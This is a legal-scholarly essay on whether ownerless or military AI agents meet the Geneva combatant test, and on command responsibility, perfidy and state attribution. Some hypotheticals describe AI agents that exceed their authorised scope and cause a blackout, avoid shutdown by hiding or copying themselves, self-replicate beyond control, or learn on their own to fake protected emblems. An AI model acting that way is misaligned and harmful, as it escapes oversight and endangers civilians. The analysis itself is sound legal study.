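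The comparison with corporations has a similar weakness. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan surveys two thousand years of nonhuman legal persons, including Roman associations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. Rajagopalan argues that all of them acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced under the law. AI agents can act without any legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human fills that role. If Rajagopalan is right, it would be easy to give an ownerless agent duties, but the agent would still lack the officeholder who made the older arrangements work.

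The proposal still matters for the combatant test, because it shows that states could choose to bind machines by the laws of war. An agent whose developers had trained it to refuse illegal acts might also go on refusing them after its principal died. It could then keep to the laws of war, at least in its outward behaviour, with nobody in charge of it. A human band without a commander can seldom do that for long, as Lieber thought events in Spain had proved.

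### The responsibility gap

If machines are not responsible for what they do, presumably somebody else must be, but philosophers have doubted for twenty years that there is always a suitable person. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He began with the ordinary idea that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could foresee and control it. The maker of a conventional machine usually could, and an operator who ignored the manual can fairly be blamed. But a machine that keeps learning in use may do something that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted or prevented. It would be unfair to blame them, and the machine itself cannot be blamed, so nobody is responsible.

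Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). His premise is that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, and the more independent it is, the less they determine its choices. The officer who sent it did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. Punishing the machine would require it to be capable of suffering, or something like it, and Sparrow doubted that a machine could be. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, and compared them to child soldiers, whose commanders cannot fully control them but who are too immature to bear the blame themselves.

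A machine's unpredictability is a poor excuse for someone who knew about it. An officer who releases a machine in a crowded city, knowing it may act unpredictably, has chosen to run that risk, and the law has long blamed people for recklessness. Marcus Schulzke has similarly argued that responsibility lies with everyone who shaped the conditions in which the machine acted, from developers to senior commanders. This seems right for most cases armies are likely to face, but it leaves open who is responsible when everyone took reasonable care and the machine still did something terrible.

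Philosophers and lawyers have tried various ways of dealing with the remainder:

- Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. The victims would have someone to hold to account, though agreeing to take the blame is not the same as deserving it.
- Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller denied that the question of blame is decisive. In their view what matters is whether the machines distribute the risks of war fairly, and public authorities should regulate their design accordingly.
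- Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should be liable for serious harm done by their autonomous weapons even when no individual has committed a crime, much as a company may have to pay for an industrial accident that was nobody's fault.

All these replies apply only when someone has put the machine to work. They easily cover the intelligence service, which intended the blackout. They cover the security firm almost as easily, since it sent an agent with hacking tools into a power company's systems and was reckless if it took too few precautions. Schulzke's reply also covers the programmer who set an agent up to act for itself and threw away the passwords, because that programmer very clearly created a risk on purpose. The authorities would still have to find the programmer to hold them responsible.

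The dead trader is the difficult case. The trader may have had no reason to expect the agent to break into anything. Even if the trader was careless, a dead person cannot be put on trial, and the heirs did not know that the agent existed. No high-ranking officer can accept responsibility for the agent, and no government can pay for the damage it did, because it belonged to neither.

This gap arises because the agent has no living owner, whereas Matthias and Sparrow worried about machines that have owners but behave unpredictably. The dead trader's agent might be simple enough for an engineer to predict every step, and there would still be nobody in charge of it. Better tools for understanding AI systems could therefore shrink Matthias's gap without affecting the one that opens when an owner dies.

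### Acting on one's own responsibility

People sometimes say that a brigand acted on his own responsibility. They mean both that no government's authority excuses what he did and that he must answer for it himself. Napoleon denied Major von Schill's officers a soldier's protection on the ground that they lacked Prussian permission, and had them shot as brigands. With human fighters, the two ideas go together so reliably that there is little reason to separate them, since a person who loses a soldier's protection can still be punished.

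With an ownerless agent, acting without authority no longer means that someone can be punished. No authority backed the blackout that the dead trader's agent caused, and there is no person to punish for it. The agent acted on its own responsibility only in the sense that no one else was responsible.

Liu borrows from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart the point that "responsible" has several meanings. The agent was responsible for the blackout in the sense that it caused it, as a storm might have. It may once have had a responsibility in the sense of a job, as a ship's captain has, but the person who gave it the job is dead. It is not responsible in the sense of being liable to punishment. The statute of the International Criminal Court, as Liu notes, covers only natural persons, so even a company cannot be a defendant there.

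Hart also used "responsibility" for a person's capacity to understand what the law requires and to act on it. If O'Keefe et al. are right about how well AI systems reason about law, an agent might be able to work out that cutting off a hospital's electricity is illegal, and still face no penalty for doing it. A diplomat with immunity is in a similar position, but the diplomat's government can waive the immunity or try the diplomat at home, and the agent has no government.

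People could arguably punish an agent by deleting it or seizing its money. Deletion would stop that copy, but whether it is a punishment or closer to clearing a mine depends partly on whether the prospect of deletion changes how agents behave. The agent that the programmer set up to stay in operation might well avoid actions that usually lead people to shut it down. Captors might even offer such an agent a version of the bargain that Lieber wanted armies to offer, in which an agent that spares hospitals can expect to be suspended rather than deleted.

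This is speculation, and the same goal could just as easily lead the agent to hide better or make more copies. Deletion may also be less final than hanging a brigand, since a hundred other copies of the agent may keep running. And the dead trader's agent may have no goal that deletion would frustrate except making money on electricity. Liu warned that when a machine can decide on violence without any prospect of accountability, the incentives to obey the rules erode. That warning seems broadly correct for ownerless agents, and any incentives they have would have to come from how somebody built them.

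### The literal test and the looser one

The threshold objection is right that the test cannot be applied literally to an AI agent, because an agent is not a person under Article 4. It cannot hold prisoner-of-war status, and immunity from prosecution is meaningless for it because nobody can prosecute it. Where an agent has a principal, the literal test applies to the people involved, and the agent is their equipment. The officers of the foreign intelligence service, for example, may or may not be combatants.

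So an ownerless agent is not a brigand or an unprivileged belligerent either. Those terms describe people who could have had a soldier's protection but do not. Applying them to the dead trader's agent would suggest that prosecutors have someone to charge. It is more accurate to say that the literal test does not apply to the agent than that the agent fails it.

The looser use still works, because much of the combatant test concerns relationships, and investigators can ask about those without assuming that the agent is a person. They can ask whether some human answers for the agent and can make it obey, and whether it serves a party to a conflict. These questions have answers, even if they are hard to find. But the usual consequence of failing the test does not carry over to agents. A human fighter who fails may face trial, whereas an agent's failure only gives investigators a reason to look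 for whoever released it or whoever controls the machines it runs on.

If the 1949 conditions only establish whether there is a human behind the machine, they add little to the law of agency, which already covers whose behalf an agent acts on and who controls it. But the combatant test is more demanding in at least one respect, because it also requires someone to have the agent under discipline. A principal can fail to do that and still be a principal. The security firm, for example, remained its agent's principal throughout the blackout but did not keep the agent to the customer website. Under agency law, the firm is a principal whose agent exceeded its instructions. If the discipline requirement makes no sense for software, there is little reason to prefer the combatant test to ordinary agency law.

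## A commander who answers for subordinates and enforces the law

Article 4(A)(2) of the Third Geneva Convention requires a commander who is "responsible for his subordinates" but does not mention discipline. Lawyers have had to work out what a person must be able to do to count as responsible.

### What "responsible" requires

The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* (2014) describes a superior as someone personally responsible for the acts of subordinates "placed under his control". On this reading, the commander must have some power over the people who did wrong, whereas the narrowest reading requires only that he take the blame. The ICRC's 1960 commentary on the Convention, edited by Jean Pictet, adds that the leader may be a civilian and answers for acts he could not prevent as well as for those he ordered. Criminal law would not hold him responsible for acts he could not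 prevent, but this condition concerns the group's status rather than his guilt.

Corn (2015) argues that a truly responsible command exists only when a unit is prepared to carry out its mission in full compliance with the laws of war. Preparation here means roughly the training and orders that a commander gives a unit before it fights, so a single crime would not show that the unit had lacked responsible command.

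Article 4's command condition covers only the commander's relation to the fighters below. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I, which also demands the internal disciplinary system, adds that the command must be responsible to a party to the conflict. A warlord who can make every fighter obey but reports to nobody might satisfy Article 4's condition but would fail Article 43's. This added requirement matters because governments must investigate and punish people who violate the laws of war, as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* explains, and they can hardly do so in a unit whose commander does not answer to them.

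### The Taliban in an American court

John Walker Lindh, an American who had joined the Taliban, was taken into US custody in Afghanistan at the end of 2001. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to kill Americans, among other offences. Lindh argued that combatant privilege protected him because he had been a soldier in the Taliban's army. In *United States v. Lindh* (2002), Judge T. S. Ellis rejected this defence. Ellis gave weight to President Bush's decision that Taliban fighters were not lawful combatants, but also applied the four conditions himself.

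Ellis found that the Taliban had no internal system of command or discipline, wore no distinctive sign and regularly attacked civilians. Lindh and his companions apparently carried their arms openly, but meeting one of the four conditions was not enough. Proof that Lindh had personally respected the laws of war would not have helped him, because Ellis considered the conduct of the Taliban as a whole. Lindh soon pleaded guilty to lesser charges and received 20 years in prison.

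The Taliban did have a supreme leader, Mullah Omar. It also controlled 90 per cent of Afghan territory when the ICRC first classified the war as international (Watts 2023, in *The West Point Companion to the ICRC Updated Commentary*, citing the ICRC's 2020 commentary on the Convention). Ellis evidently did not think that having a leader and controlling territory amounted to a system of command.

But he may have been asking the wrong question. The 2020 commentary concludes that regular armed forces do not have to meet the four conditions, even when they serve a government that the enemy does not recognise. Watts calls this the soundest view, though he would have preferred the ICRC to declare the law unsettled because states disagree. If Taliban fighters were Afghanistan's regular army, poor discipline alone did not deprive them of their status.

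The ruling is still useful for thinking about AI agents because Ellis judged command by how a group works in practice. If a state put a general in charge of a thousand agents, under Ellis's approach it would still have to show that somebody could make the agents follow the general's orders and would step in when they did not.

### Command responsibility

Responsible command is a feature of a group that helps to decide whether its members may fight. It is separate from the doctrine of command responsibility, which makes a commander criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. The ICRC points out that command responsibility also applies in civil wars, so a court can convict a rebel leader for failing to control fighters who never had a right to fight.

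A prosecutor has to prove three main things:

- the commander had effective control over the offenders, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish their crimes;
- the commander knew, or had reason to know, that they were committing crimes or were about to;
- the commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish the offenders.

Commanders are not liable merely because their subordinates committed crimes, and they have to take only the steps within their power. How much they must know to be liable depends on the court. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, explain that the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda looked for information that would have put the commander on notice. The statute of the International Criminal Court says "should have known", which Buchan and Tsagourias read as a negligence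 standard. A commander who never asks what the troops are doing can be guilty under that standard.

Formal rank does not settle whether a commander has effective control. At the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, the court's judges listed signs of control from earlier cases, including whether the commander could issue orders and get them obeyed, discipline or replace fighters, withdraw them from battle, control their weapons and money, and represent them in negotiations. Ignored orders and a malfunctioning chain of command were signs that a commander lacked control. Appeals judges acquitted Bemba in 2018, but the list is still a fair guide. Mina, the Spanish guerrilla leader who made his men respect a tariff agreed with the French, would have met several of the signs.

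Both doctrines depend on control, so each can serve as a rough check on the other. If nobody can stop or correct an agent, no court could convict anyone under command responsibility for what it does, and the agent almost certainly has no responsible commander either.

### Whether software can be a subordinate

Courts developed command responsibility for humans who command other humans, but Buchan and Tsagourias argue that it can also cover a commander's relation to an autonomous cyber weapon. Soldiers make their own decisions but are still subordinates, because they work within an organised system of procedures, equipment and legal authority that limits what they may decide. A cyber weapon can work within the same system, although the commander controls it by technical rather than personal means.

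A commander is liable only for subordinates' crimes, but software may be unable to commit one. Buchan and Tsagourias give two answers to this difficulty. The more ambitious is that an advanced weapon can know, in the thin sense the court's statute requires, that its target will be destroyed. The one they prefer is that "crime" here means a wrongful act, whatever the state of mind behind it. A commander must still stop a soldier who starts killing civilians, for example, even if the soldier is too mentally ill to be guilty. The second answer is much more convincing because it doesn't require anyone to settle what software knows. It is also compatible with the December 2025 draft from the Geneva talks, in which the laws of war bind people and states but not machines.

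Buchan and Tsagourias limit their analogy to agents that remain under command. In their view, an agent that carries out an order differently because it processes information differently is still carrying out the order, and so remains under command. So does an agent that picks its own targets, if they are of the kind the commander described. But a "rogue" weapon, which acts on its own initiative to pursue a goal outside the framework of command, is beyond the commander's effective control, so command responsibility cannot arise.

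The security firm's agent could fit either description. The firm wanted it to find weaknesses, and it found one, so perhaps it only misjudged the boundaries of its job. But the firm had restricted it to the customer website, and tripping a town's breakers was not part of any test. If every serious overreach made an agent rogue, operators would escape this form of liability in the worst cases. Buchan and Tsagourias partly guard against that. They say the duty to control a weapon continues after its launch, and that a reasonable commander would not deploy one without being able to control it or predict its behaviour. But judges in the Bemba case held that a commander must have effective control at least when the crimes are about to be committed. A commander who carelessly lost control earlier might escape this charge, though perhaps not others.

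Neither ownerless agent has a commander under this analysis. The programmer who set an agent up to act for itself shaped everything it does, but courts have consistently held that influence, however strong, is not control. Buchan and Tsagourias would treat a programmer outside the chain of command as a commander only in exceptional cases, where the programmer and the operational commander jointly control the weapon.

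The dead trader's heirs are closer to successor commanders, who take over a unit after its members have committed crimes. Courts have so far refused to hold successors liable for crimes committed before they took over. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree, and argue that a new commander who learns that a weapon has committed crimes must reassess, reprogram or decommission it. The heirs are civilians and the blackout happened in peacetime, so this is only an analogy, but it seems a sensible one. If the heirs learned of the agent and obtained its passwords, they would control it from that day and have a duty to act.

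### What commanding an agent would involve

*Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) turns the doctrine into a design standard. Many governments want "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, a phrase the United States has criticised as ambiguous. Miller, a U.S. Army lawyer, would define it as the control that responsible command needs. On this definition, commanders must be able to understand what a weapon can and cannot do, explain this to their forces, limit at least when and where it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected. The Geneva draft similarly calls for a responsible chain of command, but gives less detail about what the commander needs from the machine.

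Orders carry over to software easily. In Miller's example, an autonomous weapon hunts tanks and mistakes civilian objects for tanks slightly more often than a human would. A commander could still use it lawfully by confining it to stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little civilian traffic. An agent in a computer network can have similar limits, such as a list of systems it may enter and a time when it must stop. Buchan and Tsagourias maintain that software does not refuse orders and only processes them differently. That no longer seems right for agents built on language models, which can decline an instruction. O'Keefe et al. want them to decline illegal ones, much as soldiers should.

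Supervision is harder, because an agent may choose and attack a target within nanoseconds or send back more data than anyone can read. It may also be out of contact. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, ran on a network with no internet connection, so its operators could not communicate with it after releasing it. Miller proposes deciding beforehand what a weapon should do if it loses contact. It may carry on if the mission would be lawful without supervision, and otherwise it must stop attacking. An ownerless agent may still have such instructions, but nobody can revise them when they turn out to be wrong.

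A commander must also be able to stop an agent, by recoding it or switching it off. That may be impossible if the agent is inside a closed enemy network, and Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that the commander may then have to warn the enemy that the weapon is there. Nobody could have given the power company such a warning about the trader's agent, because the only person who knew of it was dead. The company's engineers might manage to shut the agent out, but that would not make them its commanders.

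Investigation matters most when a weapon does something nobody could have foreseen. Rebecca Crootof has argued that autonomous weapons create a loophole, because a commander who took every reasonable precaution is not liable for a complete surprise. Miller replies that the same fault can be a surprise only once. If a satellite-guided bomb goes astray because of an unexpected fault, the commander may have broken no law, but must find out why before using such bombs again in risky conditions. A commander who ignores the accident can be liable for the next one.

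Miller's reply works well for a bomb with one faulty part. But an AI agent may go wrong in a different way each time, so a commander could investigate every accident properly and still be surprised by the next. After several unrelated surprises, unpredictability should perhaps count as a known defect itself. Miller also accepts that investigators may be unable to tell why an AI system acted as it did. In that case, commanders would probably have to restrict the weapon severely or give it up.

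Punishment has the least obvious counterpart for AI agents, which cannot serve prison sentences. But the statute of the International Criminal Court requires commanders to "repress" crimes, a word the Bemba judges defined broadly enough to include restraining and holding back. For software, Buchan and Tsagourias take this to mean correcting the defect, or withdrawing the weapon until it is safe to use. Correction has one advantage over punishment, because an operator who can reach every copy of an agent can correct them all, while a court martial may not deter the rest of the regiment.

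The disciplinary system in Article 43 has a workable equivalent for software. It would include tested limits on what the agent may do, someone who watches for breaches, and a reliable way to correct or withdraw the agent after one. The security firm had little of this. It told its agent to stay on the website but apparently had no technical barrier to stop it from leaving, and nobody intervened before the lights went out. The combatant test is worth using because, under its command condition, the missing barrier and the lack of supervision would count against the firm, which they do not under the agency-law definition of a principal.

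### Conduct of the group and conduct of the individual

The other three conditions are wearing a distinctive sign, carrying arms openly and respecting the laws of war. All three apply to the group, but according to the 2020 commentary each fighter must also wear the sign and carry arms openly to keep prisoner-of-war status. For respect for the laws of war, only the group's record counts.

Watts sees no source for an individual duty to wear a sign, since Article 4 does not state one. He would let fighters without a sign keep their status and prosecute them for the deception. That seems fairer to humans, who need the Convention's protection most once they are captured.

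The group conditions fit a lone AI agent badly. Article 4(A)(2) covers "members" of militias and volunteer corps, and the dead trader's agent belongs to no group. The visibility conditions are awkward even for a state's agents. The officers who run the foreign intelligence service's agent could wear uniforms at their desks, which might satisfy the treaty's wording but would give the power company no information. An identifying code in the agent's network traffic would be closer to a distinctive sign, but it would also help defenders block the agent, so few states are likely to adopt one.

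The visibility conditions, like the law on perfidy, are meant to stop fighters from exploiting the protection given to others. That purpose carries over to software more easily.

### Perfidy between AI systems

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting the enemy to trust that the law protects someone, while intending to betray that trust. The classic example is pretending to surrender and then opening fire. Ordinary tricks, such as camouflage and decoys, remain lawful.

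*AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by the legal scholars White, Kwik and Velenczei in Articles of War, describes a convoy of uncrewed vehicles that broadcasts the codes of a medical transport. One of the defending side's AI systems classifies the convoy as medical, and a second withholds fire. The convoy then launches armed drones and kills people. No human on the defending side saw the signal, so it is unclear whose trust the attacker betrayed. Software arguably has no beliefs and only calculates that the convoy is probably medical.

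White, Kwik and Velenczei answer that trust should be defined functionally. If a false signal leads a system to hold back an attack as the law requires, the system has relied on the signal in the way that matters. Otherwise, they argue, armies would face a "compliance paradox" in which the more faithfully an army built its systems to spare ambulances, the easier it would be to attack with false ambulances. Armies would respond by building systems that ignored the signals. This is a strong argument, because the rule exists to keep such signals usable. The argument also covers subtler tricks, such as seemingly random noise that a human would not notice but that one AI system recognises as the mark of a medical convoy.

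Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, describes perfidy as requiring "a mental state capable of consciousness and intentionality". The 2026 argument in Articles of War accordingly covers only deception that the human designers or operators intended, and leaves open what to do when a learning system develops the deception by itself. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?*, Kwik and Wiese (2025) analyse this possibility. The Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025) summarises their warning that AI agents defending military networks could learn to imitate protected symbols such as the Red Cross emblem, because doing so makes attackers stop their attack.

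The defending system makes a decision that its army would otherwise have left to a soldier, so it is reasonable to treat deceiving the system as deceiving the army. This is why a functional kind of trust can be enough in the defending machine, even if perfidy requires a real intention behind the attacking one. An ownerless agent acts for nobody, so there is no human whose intention could make its deception perfidy. If it learned on its own to pose as a hospital's computer, it would do all the damage of perfidy without, on a strict reading, committing it. This is a good reason to judge such agents by the effects of what they do.

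### An agent that never breaks a rule

Suppose that the ownerless agent that spends a war disabling military radars came from a programmer acting alone, who then deleted the passwords. The agent attaches the same identifying code to everything it sends, makes no attempt to hide in the networks it attacks, and leaves civilian systems alone. For a year it does nothing that the laws of war would forbid a soldier to do. It has met the three conduct conditions about as well as software could, but it still fails the combatant test, because nobody commands it and good conduct cannot make up for a missing commander. (It also belongs to neither side.)

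A militia whose members occasionally murder prisoners may keep its status if it complies overall and punishes the murderers, while an agent with a spotless record has no status because it has no commander. A commander matters because he can receive new information, act on it and be punished for ignoring it. An agent's year of good conduct is evidence only about that year. If the enemy later turned a disused radar station into a hospital, nobody could tell the agent. If the agent then made its first serious mistake by attacking the hospital, nobody would investigate, and it might well repeat the mistake at the next converted station.

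A careful programmer could have built the agent to check public lists of hospitals and stop when the governments announced a ceasefire. This would weaken the case for insisting on a commander, but the enemy would have to rely on code it had probably never inspected. Human commanders break promises too, but the enemy can at least try to punish them for it.

Overall the result seems sensible, partly because it is not unfair to anyone. Requiring a group to meet every condition can be harsh on its human members. Lindh, for example, faced trial for fighting because of how the Taliban organised itself and behaved. The radar agent, by contrast, has no liberty or immunity to lose.

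But it matters which condition an agent fails. The intelligence service's agent fails because it has no sign, although its officers may control it completely. Anyone can recognise the radar agent, but it fails because it has no commander. Investigators who want to find a person to hold to account should therefore ask about command first and treat the conduct conditions as evidence of how dangerous an agent is.

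## When an agent's acts count as the acts of a state

To pass the combatant test in Article 4(A)(2) of the Third Geneva Convention, a militia must belong to a party to the conflict as well as have a responsible commander. Belonging to a party connects the group to a government, whereas responsible command only connects its fighters to an officer. The belonging requirement may be easier to apply to AI agents than the command requirement, because courts have worked out in some detail when a government is responsible for what others do, and those rules do not depend on anyone being eligible for prisoner-of-war status.

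### Belonging to a party

The Convention does not define "belong". The Israeli military court in the Kassem case called belonging to a party to the conflict the most basic condition for irregular fighters and complained that legal writers had overlooked it. The judgment, as given in the ICRC's *Israel, Military Prosecutor v. Kassem and Others*, concerned members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine. One defendant testified that he was captured in military dress, carrying a pass with his name and serial number. The court replied that Israel was at war with Jordan, not with the Popular Front, and that the Popular Front did not belong to Jordan. Jordan had outlawed the organisation and used arms against it, and no government at war with Israel accepted responsibility for the organisation's acts.

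The court thought the laws of war work only if each side is responsible for its own forces, regular and irregular. It believed states had added the requirement after two world wars so that someone could be held accountable when irregulars broke the rules. Some governments in exile had already formally taken on irregulars, as the Dutch did in a September 1944 decree on resistance fighters at home.

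The court added that even regular units fall outside the Convention if they do not yield to their state's authority. That would again leave Major von Schill's hussars without protection, and it is hard to reconcile with Article 4, whose text sets no conditions for members of a state's armed forces. The court did not need this point to decide the case, since nobody claimed that the Popular Front was a regular army. The judgment also makes a fighter's status depend on whether a government will acknowledge him, and governments often have good reasons not to. The ICRC's 1960 commentary requires only a relationship in fact between the group and the state, and accepts a tacit agreement if the group's operations show clearly which side it is fighting for.

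Thirty years after Kassem, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, ICTY (1999), considered the meaning of "belonging" again in its appeal judgment on Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The trial judges had acquitted Tadić of "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions, which are crimes only in a war between states. Yugoslavia had formally withdrawn its army from Bosnia in May 1992, so the appeal judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army that remained was fighting on Yugoslavia's behalf. They started from the combatant test, reasoning that if a militia belongs to a foreign state, the war it is fighting is international. They found the meaning of "belonging" "far from clear or precise", but concluded that the state must control the fighters, and that the fighters must depend on the state and owe it allegiance.

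An ownerless agent has its best chance of belonging to a side under the 1960 commentary, which accepts a tacit agreement. The agent that spent a year disabling one side's radars made it obvious which side it was helping. But even a tacit agreement needs two parties, and the government that benefited may not have known that the agent existed. If that government later found the agent's servers and kept them running, the agent would depend on it. Allegiance is a stranger thing to look for in software, and almost the only good evidence of it would be that the agent obeyed the government. An agent that did so would have a principal and would no longer be ownerless.

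### Overall control and effective control

The Tadić judges found no test of control in the laws of war, so they borrowed one from the law of state responsibility. The leading case in that field was Nicaragua's claim against the United States, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had paid, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for the contras' conduct in general. To establish that wider responsibility, Nicaragua had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed their crimes. The contras' heavy dependence on American money was not enough, because they could have committed the crimes without American control.

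The Tadić judges thought this too strict for an organised group. Their alternative was "overall control", set out in extracts in *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, a digest kept by the IRMCT, the tribunal's successor. A state has overall control if it helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as paying, training or equipping the group. It does not have to choose the targets or give orders for each operation. The judges reasoned that members of an organised group normally conform to its chain of command, so a state that controls the group as a whole can be held responsible for its members' acts. A lone individual has no such structure, so an individual's act counts as the state's only if the state gave specific instructions for that act or publicly approved it afterwards.

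Suppose a defence ministry pays a militia and helps the militia's general plan a spring campaign, and one of the militia's platoons then burns a village that nobody had discussed. Under the overall control test, the burning is the state's act. Under the effective control test, it is the state's act only if the ministry controlled the operation in which the village burned.

The judges found that Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army, so the war was international. In 2007 the International Court of Justice kept effective control as its test for state responsibility, but accepted that overall control might be suitable for classifying a war. Legal scholars writing in the ICRC's online casebook think that "belonging" is wider than either form of control. This makes sense for humans, because a broad reading of "belonging" protects captives, while a broad reading of attribution,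 the legal step that treats conduct as the act of a state, holds a government responsible for crimes it neither ordered nor could have stopped. A captured AI agent needs no protection, so this reason for a broad reading does not apply, and the stricter rules of attribution seem a better guide.

The Čelebići appeal of 2001, a later ruling in the IRMCT digest, may matter more for AI. The judges said that a state could have overall control of forces that chose their own means and tactics, as long as they shared in a common strategy. An agent's freedom to decide how to reach a goal therefore need not, on its own, prevent its acts from counting as those of the state that set the goal.

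### An army's agent that obeys or overreaches

The standard statement of the rules comes from the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly merely took note of them, but courts rely on them heavily. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and also breaches one of its obligations. Four of the articles on attribution matter most for AI agents:

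- Article 4 makes the conduct of state organs, which include the armed forces, the conduct of the state.
- Article 7 keeps it so when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, provided that it is acting in its official capacity.
- Article 8 covers people outside the government who are in fact acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers any other conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own.

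Suppose that during a war, an army cyber unit releases an agent into the enemy's networks with orders to shut down the pumps at a naval fuel depot. If the agent does exactly that, attribution is easy. The officers who released it are part of the army, so the shutdown is the state's act under Article 4. The same would be true if they had shelled the depot.

Suppose instead that the agent goes on from the depot to the town's waterworks, which its orders had placed off limits, and shuts that down too. If a soldier had done this, the state would be responsible under Article 7. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used the means it gave them. Spain's government had defended such a rule in 1898 on the practical ground that victims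 usually cannot prove whether an official was acting on orders. That reason is even stronger for software, because its orders may exist only in a file on the attacking army's machines.

However, Article 7 covers the conduct of an organ, person or entity, and an AI agent may be none of these. The legal scholar Bérénice Boutin argued in 2023 that the most autonomous weapons create a problem for the rules on attribution, because a state is responsible only if human conduct caused the violation. In Boutin's view, the link between the two is strong enough when an operator controls the weapon or can override it, and also when software only advises an officer, because commanders decided to adopt the system. It is too weak when nobody can intervene after launch. Boutin would therefore treat such a weapon as though it were acting under the state's direction and control, as a private person might under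 Article 8.

*Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta 2024, Journal of International Criminal Justice) rejects both the problem and the solution. If deciding to adopt a system is enough to link a state to violations in the easier cases, Gaeta sees no reason why deciding to launch an unstoppable weapon should not be enough too. Gaeta's more fundamental objection is that attribution does not depend on causation. Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the Commission's rules, described attribution as a normative operation. A state cannot physically act, so the law assigns to it the acts of people who perform its functions. A weapon remains a tool, however sophisticated it is. If soldiers launch an attack with it, the attack belongs to their state, including any strikes they did not intend.

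Gaeta has the better argument, partly because treating an agent as a kind of private person could let a state reduce its responsibility by giving vaguer orders. The ICTY would attribute a lone individual's act to a state only if the state had given specific instructions for it or approved it later. A cyber unit that told its agent simply to weaken the enemy's supply lines would have given no instructions about waterworks. Treating the agent as equipment removes the incentive to give vague orders. It also removes the need to ask whether the agent was acting in an official capacity, because an army's agent has no private capacity, unlike a soldier, who may be acting privately when he robs a shop while on leave.

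In 2013, Alessandro Guarino proposed recognising autonomous software as a "state agent" in its own right and requiring a signature or watermark in its code. Gaeta finds this proposal unconvincing too. A government running a secret operation would presumably leave the mark out.

The result could be different if the army hired a security firm to run the same operation. The firm is a state organ only if the law makes it one, but its conduct can also count as the state's if the law has given it public powers, such as the police powers some countries once gave railway companies. A state that gives outsiders lawful instructions is not generally responsible if they carry them out unlawfully. The shutdown of the waterworks would be the state's act if it was incidental to the firm's mission or if the army had effective control of the operation, but not if it clearly went beyond the mission and the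 army had no such control. If the army and the firm each ran a copy of the same agent and both copies made the same mistake, the state could therefore be responsible only for the army's copy. This is hard to defend as policy, because it gives armies a reason to hire contractors for their least predictable operations.

### Private copies and public praise

Suppose that a group of patriotic hackers steals a copy of the army's agent and uses it against the enemy's banks. The army wrote the code, but that does not make the agent's acts attributable to the state. In 2017 the United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the WannaCry attack, even though the attack used a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. The United States had an obvious interest in blaming the tool's user rather than its maker, but that view fits the rules.

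The army's own dealings with the hackers could make their attacks count as the state's. Money and servers alone would not be enough under either test of control. If army officers also helped plan the campaign, and the hackers had something like a chain of command, the army would probably have overall control. Under the Nicaragua test, only the attacks that the army effectively controlled would count as the state's.

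If the agent had copied itself without help, no outsider's decision would separate the copy from the officers who launched the original. By Gaeta's reasoning, the copy's attacks would still be part of the officers' attack, and so acts of the state, even after the unit could no longer stop it. A runaway military agent fails the condition of responsible command, but the state may still be responsible for its acts. The law sets no obvious end date for that responsibility, and a copy could become active years after the war has ended.

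Under Article 11, private conduct becomes an act of the state if the state adopts it as its own. Praise is not enough, so the defence minister could call the hackers heroes on television without making the hack an act of the state. The best-known example of adoption is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' initial attack as Iran's act, although Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. The occupation became an act of the Iranian state after Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the militants would stay and keep their hostages to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities endorsed the policy.

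The minister would therefore have to claim the bank attacks as the state's own or decide that they should continue. A state can also adopt some acts and not others, for instance the attack on the bank that held the enemy navy's accounts but not the attack on a savings bank. The Tadić judges wrote more loosely of public endorsement or approval, so a lawyer for the banks could at least base an argument on the minister's speech.

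### Intention, causation and foreseeable harm

Attributing an act to a state does not show that the state has broken the law. Suppose the army's agent spreads from the enemy's port into the power grid of a neutral country and damages its generators. If Gaeta is right, the damage is the attacking state's act. Whether it is also an illegal use of force against the neutral country depends on the requirements of Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits force between states.

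Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, examines whether a breach of the prohibition requires intention and causation. Lawyers have paid little attention to this because a state that drops a bomb has usually both meant to use force and plainly caused the damage. With AI, one can be present without the other. In one of Buchan's examples, a state sends a drone into another country to kill a terrorist, but faulty facial recognition leads it to kill a civilian. In a variation, the drone is operating along a border and kills someone in a third country. In another example, an enemy works out how a system recognises military targets and puts stickers on a civilian building so that the system attacks it.

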